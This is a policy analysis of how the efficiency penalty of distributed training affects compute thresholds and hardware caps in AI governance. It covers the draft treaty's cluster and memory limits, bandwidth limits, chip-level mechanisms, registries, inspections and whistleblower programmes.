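A hardware limit helps enforce a training limit only if a site below the hardware limit would take impractically long to reach the training limit. The executive order didn't meet this condition, but it was meant to keep the government informed, and it also required developers to report the training run. The draft treaty meets the condition for new models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call optimistic.

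The treaty's limit on further training of existing models, 10²³ FLOP, is harder to protect in this way because the same site would reach it in 73 days on the same assumptions. Reinforcement learning usually runs at 5% to 20% utilisation, so it would take between six months and two years to reach the limit.

### Where the penalty enters

These times are for one site working alone. For several sites working together, the time is

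time = penalty × target / (number of sites × speed of one site)

The target is the compute a centralised run would need to train an equally good model. The penalty is measured in chip time, so it includes time chips spend waiting. A cap on chips per site lowers each site's speed, and limits on memory and links raise the penalty. Registries and inspections reduce the number of unmonitored sites and how long they can operate before someone notices.

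A rule that sets a threshold on a model's training compute should not adjust for the penalty, because the same threshold applies to developers with one large site, who have no penalty. A discount for inefficient runs would also require each developer to estimate its own penalty, and developers would have an incentive to exaggerate it. The operations a run performs are much easier to count.

The drawback is that the threshold then covers some weak models. Suppose three developers each use just over 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to come under SB 53. One trains at a single site, and the other two split their runs, with compute multipliers of 2 and 10. Their models are as good as those from centralised runs of 10²⁶, 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The last of these runs is only just at the EU's threshold, although the developer used ten times as much compute. Rahman estimates that overtraining a small model by a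 factor of about 50, even at a single large site, also produces a model worth only about 21% of the compute used.

This error is safe for a regulator who wants to catch every dangerous model, because inefficient training never lets a stronger model than expected stay below the threshold. It only means that a run crosses the threshold with a weaker model. Better training methods, however, do let stronger models stay below it. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Rahman assumes for today's world, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years earlier.

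*The Closing Window* (2026) names two conditions for training thresholds to work: dangerous models must require large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must be safe. Better training methods undermine the second condition, because they can make models below the threshold dangerous. As the penalty for training on limited hardware falls, developers have less need for large clusters, which undermines the first condition. The penalty therefore matters mainly for rules on hardware.

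### A procedure for setting a hardware cap

A drafter can turn an estimate of the penalty into a cap in five steps.

1. **Choose the capability to prevent.** Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. The practical substitute is to name existing models that have the capability or come close to it.
2. **Convert it to centralised-equivalent compute.** This is what a well-proportioned run at one site would need with current methods. An old model's training compute is too high a figure. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but three years of threefold progress would reduce the compute needed for a similar model to about 8 × 10²³.
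3. **Apply the lowest plausible penalty.** The cap has to hold against a developer who trains more efficiently than expected.
4. **Add a margin for better methods.** It should cover the progress that the drafter expects before the next review.
5. **Set a review date.** The drafter should choose it together with the margin, since a longer interval needs a larger one.

Suppose an agreement lets each developer keep some chips outside monitored facilities. It is meant to prevent models as good as those from a centralised run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the drafter expects nobody to train for longer than 740 days. An H100 using 8-bit numbers at 40% of its peak performs 5 × 10²² operations in that time. Without any penalty, about 200 chips would be enough to match the centralised run, and a higher penalty raises the number in proportion.

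| Assumed penalty | Cap with no margin | Cap for one year, if methods improve threefold a year | Cap for two years, if methods improve by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 200 H100s | 66 | 88 |
| 2 | 400 H100s | 130 | 180 |
| 10 | 2,000 H100s | 660 | 880 |

Rahman assumes the rate of 50% a year for a world in which a treaty partly suppresses research. A training run that starts just before the review uses the methods available on its first day until it ends, so the margin only has to cover progress up to the review.

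Assuming a penalty of 10 instead of 2 raises the cap fivefold, from 400 chips to 2,000. If the drafter assumes 10 and the real penalty is 2, a developer with 2,000 chips could train the equivalent of a 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, five times the intended limit. If the drafter assumes 2 and the real penalty is 10, a developer with 400 chips could train only the equivalent of a 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP model. The rule still keeps training under the limit, but it also burdens owners of 400 to 2,000 chips who could not have reached it. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, their hardware is worth $12 million to $60 million.

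The penalty also depends on how many sites the developer has to combine. If each site may hold 16 chips, 400 chips fill 25 sites and 2,000 fill 125. For 34 small sites, the lowest combination of published figures gives a penalty of about 2, though 3 to 6 is more likely. A penalty of 10 could be roughly right for 125 sites, but it would be too high for a cautious assumption. Even a penalty of 2 is safe to assume only if the rule also keeps developers from connecting their sites with fast fibre, because a large company with its own cables may face almost no penalty.

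The expected length of a run matters as much as the penalty. If inspectors could reliably discover a run within six months, the drafter could allow four times as many chips. Rahman agrees that the risk of discovery grows with time and would push a developer towards shorter runs. But a drafter who relies on such inspections needs evidence that they work, and none have taken place yet.

### How long a cap lasts

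Better training methods require a lower cap for two reasons. First, some methods reduce the loss from splitting a run. These can at best bring the penalty down to 1, meaning no loss, so a drafter who assumed a penalty of 2 would have set the cap at most twice as high as it should be. Second, some methods make all training more efficient. These gains have no such limit, so they matter more over several years.

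Scher and colleagues conclude that if training methods keep improving threefold a year, the size at which a cluster needs monitoring must also shrink threefold a year. Starting from 16 H100s, this limit would be about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three. They therefore want to restrict research into training methods, which they concede is normally a bad idea. They also mention 8 H100s as a possible later limit. If methods improved by 50% a year instead, the limit would halve roughly every 20 months.

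Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given quality by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A jump of that size would immediately use up either margin in the table, so a rule needs a way to change the cap between reviews as well as a fixed review date.

Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change the training thresholds or the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. The EU's procedure gives no formula for updates. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically, which would respond to the growth of frontier training runs. But if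 the purpose is to catch every model above a fixed level of ability, the threshold would need to fall as training methods improve.

Small clusters are hard to find, so a cap calculated from the penalty may be too low to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think that clusters below 100 may be quite hard to find. They chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because a lower one would be harder to enforce, and partly because very few individuals own that many.

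### How an estimate changed a proposal

The draft treaty originally defined a monitored cluster by its computing capacity alone. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how work on Rahman's simulator led to a second criterion. A cluster now also needs monitoring if it has more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

The old definition allowed sites with fifty A100s, which have more than three times as much memory, so they can train larger models. Rahman estimates that the new limit cuts the largest model that fits on an unmonitored site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer then has to accept a badly overtrained model or split each replica between sites, which also reduces efficiency.

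MIRI's two publications give different figures for the effect on cost. The blog post, from April 2026, claims that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models. Rahman's paper, published a month later, puts the increase at roughly 50% for a prohibited run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The blog post may refer to larger runs or to an earlier version of the calculation, but it doesn't give the size of the runs in FLOP. The paper's figure is better to cite because it is for a run of a stated size.

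According to both publications, the developer would need about five times as many sites. This is consistent with a 50% increase in cost because the sites would be smaller. If the limit shrinks each site from 50 A100 chips to 16, five times as many sites would contain 1.6 times as many chips.

An extra 50% would hardly deter a government, so most of the benefit has to come from the number of sites. Each one needs a building, a delivery of chips and people to maintain it, all of which others might notice. Rahman presents the amendment this way and writes that it makes evasion expensive but not impossible. The blog post goes further, saying the amendment "closes the distributed training loophole", which the paper's figures don't support.

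Rahman expects little burden on other users, since research workstations and single eight-chip H100 servers stay well below 1,280 GB. Rahman also says that registration would usually affect only clusters of 17 or more specialised chips. That is true of chips with 80 GB each, but nine GH200s with 144 GB each would exceed 1,280 GB. As memory per chip grows, the rule will cover smaller groups of chips, so the memory figure needs a review date as well.

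*The Closing Window* says the memory limit may be enough. If it isn't, the paper suggests lowering the permitted cluster size, which would make monitoring harder and more intrusive, or having intelligence agencies look for such runs.

### Limits on links

A limit on the links between groups of chips can also make training across them inefficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes this mainly as a way to verify what a data centre is doing. Inspectors would let 128 chips, for example, communicate quickly with each other but allow only a slow connection to the outside, fast enough to deliver a trained model's text output but too slow for training gradients. They could then confirm, without seeing any code, that the chips are not part of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing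 technology, as long as inspectors have physical access.

The size of the penalty from the limit depends on the training method. Suppose the 128 chips are H100s running a model with 100 billion parameters. At 40% utilisation, they could process about 250,000 tokens per second, which is 8 Mbit/s of text at 4 bytes per token. Exchanging the model's 16-bit gradients over that connection would take 4.6 days, while the chips need 12 seconds to compute a training step of a million tokens. The limit would therefore make ordinary data parallelism more than 30,000 times slower.

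Low-communication methods make the limit much less restrictive. Kryś and colleagues write that these methods often reduce exchanges between replicas by a factor of 500, which would cut the penalty to about 70. That is still prohibitive, but compressed updates would lower it further. A drafter should recalculate the penalty with the best published method at each review and allow no more bandwidth than the permitted use needs.

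The link speeds in the older hardware rules had a different aim. MIRI explains that the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s is slower than the links in AI data centres but faster than almost any other internet connection, so ordinary people wouldn't break the rule by accident. This limit doesn't ensure a large slowdown. For sites with 16 H100s and a model with 58 billion parameters, a training step takes 55 seconds and exchanging gradients at 25 Gbit/s takes about 70 seconds, so the run takes only 2.3 times as long even if the chips wait for every exchange. The treaty therefore depends on its separate clause that chips working on a task together count as one cluster, and on inspectors who can enforce that clause.

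The 300 Gbit/s threshold in the American rule was close to the bandwidth that training needed with the methods used at the time. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and found that 80% utilisation required 222 Gbit/s with data parallelism but only 7.5 Gbit/s with DiLoCo at H = 100. A rule that defines a cluster by its data-centre links would miss a run that uses the newer method.

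### Fixed groups of chips

Manufacturers could also build a limit into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs. The first is a fixed set, in which each chip can exchange data quickly only with the other chips in its group. This idea comes from a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The second is an adjustable cap, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and may connect to a limited number of others. A regulator can change that number later.

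Both designs rely on a high penalty for training across groups. If the penalty were close to 1, a developer with enough groups would lose almost nothing, and the size of each group would hardly matter. When better methods lower the penalty, a regulator could tighten an adjustable cap, but a fixed set keeps the size and link speed that looked safe when the chips were made. O'Gara and colleagues leave open the right values for both designs and are unsure whether regulators could change a cap remotely without creating security weaknesses.

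The operator of a fixed set must be able to replace broken chips without being able to add others. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a group of 128 chips would lose one about every 16 days. Encrypting the traffic between chips could help, because only authorised chips would receive the keys. The H100 can already encrypt its connection to a server's main processor, but O'Gara and colleagues think its faster links would need additional hardware.

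None of this will be available soon. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop similar on-chip controls, and another 4 years until enough chips have them. Scher and Thiergart's external limit could be ready earlier because on-site inspectors would do part of the work.

O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken limits on cluster size the most, and to have less effect on location checks and on licences that let a chip perform only a certain number of operations. These licences work even if decentralised training loses little efficiency, because they limit total operations and an inefficient run uses up more of them.

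### Chips, inspectors and whistleblowers

Rahman and other analysts think that developers could combine small sites to pass current thresholds, at a higher cost than with one large site. Rahman concludes that limits on cluster size are not enough by themselves and rates six additional measures:

| Measure | Effect on companies and other non-state groups | Effect on states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
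| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These are judgements, not measurements, and Rahman recommends only the first four. A higher efficiency penalty makes each of them more effective. The developer needs more chips, and so has more purchases to hide from a registry. More sites also mean more staff who might report the run. Rahman suggests modelling rewards for informants on the American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays them 10% to 30% of the resulting fine. A bill to create a similar programme for violations of chip export controls had passed the Senate by the time of the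 paper. The precedent for inspections is nuclear arms control, under which the United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year between 2011 and 2022.

MIRI's blog post says it is "highly unlikely" that a large run could stay secret under these measures, partly because it would need tens of thousands of sites. That argument is convincing for a frontier-scale run but weaker near the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, where a developer would need far fewer sites and fewer people would know about them.

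Epoch AI considers the supply of chips the harder obstacle, so it expects training runs over the internet to stay behind the frontier this decade. But it warns that governments could be left "scrambling to catch up" if frontier training no longer depended on a handful of large companies.

Epoch AI's argument conflicts with MIRI's less than it seems to, because the two concern different training targets. With a penalty of 10, matching Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within two years would take about 100,000 H100s, or 0.6% of the world's stock of AI chips. A registry could miss many small owners and still reveal a gap of that size. For a target of 10²⁵ FLOP and a penalty of 4, about 800 chips would be enough, or 0.005% of the stock. Epoch AI's argument is therefore reassuring about the frontier but much less so about a low, fixed threshold, which a registry could help enforce only if it were almost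 complete.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, computing governance researchers quoted by Transformer in 2025, also had frontier models in mind when they called fears about tracking overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing capacity to train such models, even across several locations, and governments can follow their purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts and could share that information. According to the article, each data centre would still be too big to hide, and laying fibre between them would require visible construction.

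These points still hold for runs by large companies, but they apply less well to small sites that use low-communication methods, which need neither large buildings nor new cables. Ansari reports that cloud monitoring software identified AI training with 95% accuracy when customers had no reason to disguise it, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who do. Erdil cautions in the same Transformer article that reinforcement learning is less well understood. If it made up a larger share of training, the penalty on which these controls depend would also be lower.

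Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about who would be responsible for a decentralised model. If a network has no central operator, a government may find nobody to hold accountable and no single place where it could shut down the training or use of a dangerous model. They also expect capable models to spread to more groups, especially because developers can improve an existing model without fast links. They think government intervention may still be unnecessary if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in time, and that these networks could bring benefits such as training on private data that never leaves its owner.

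People disagree about whether thresholds deserve this much effort. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article, calls them imperfect but one of the best options available for identifying models that need closer scrutiny. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts them only for a temporary purpose, such as ensuring that a few leading companies talk to the government. If a threshold only starts a conversation of that kind, an error in the estimated penalty does little harm, because the worst result is an unnecessary report about a weak model. The same error could allow someone to train a prohibited model under a treaty that relies on small sites being too inefficient to matter.
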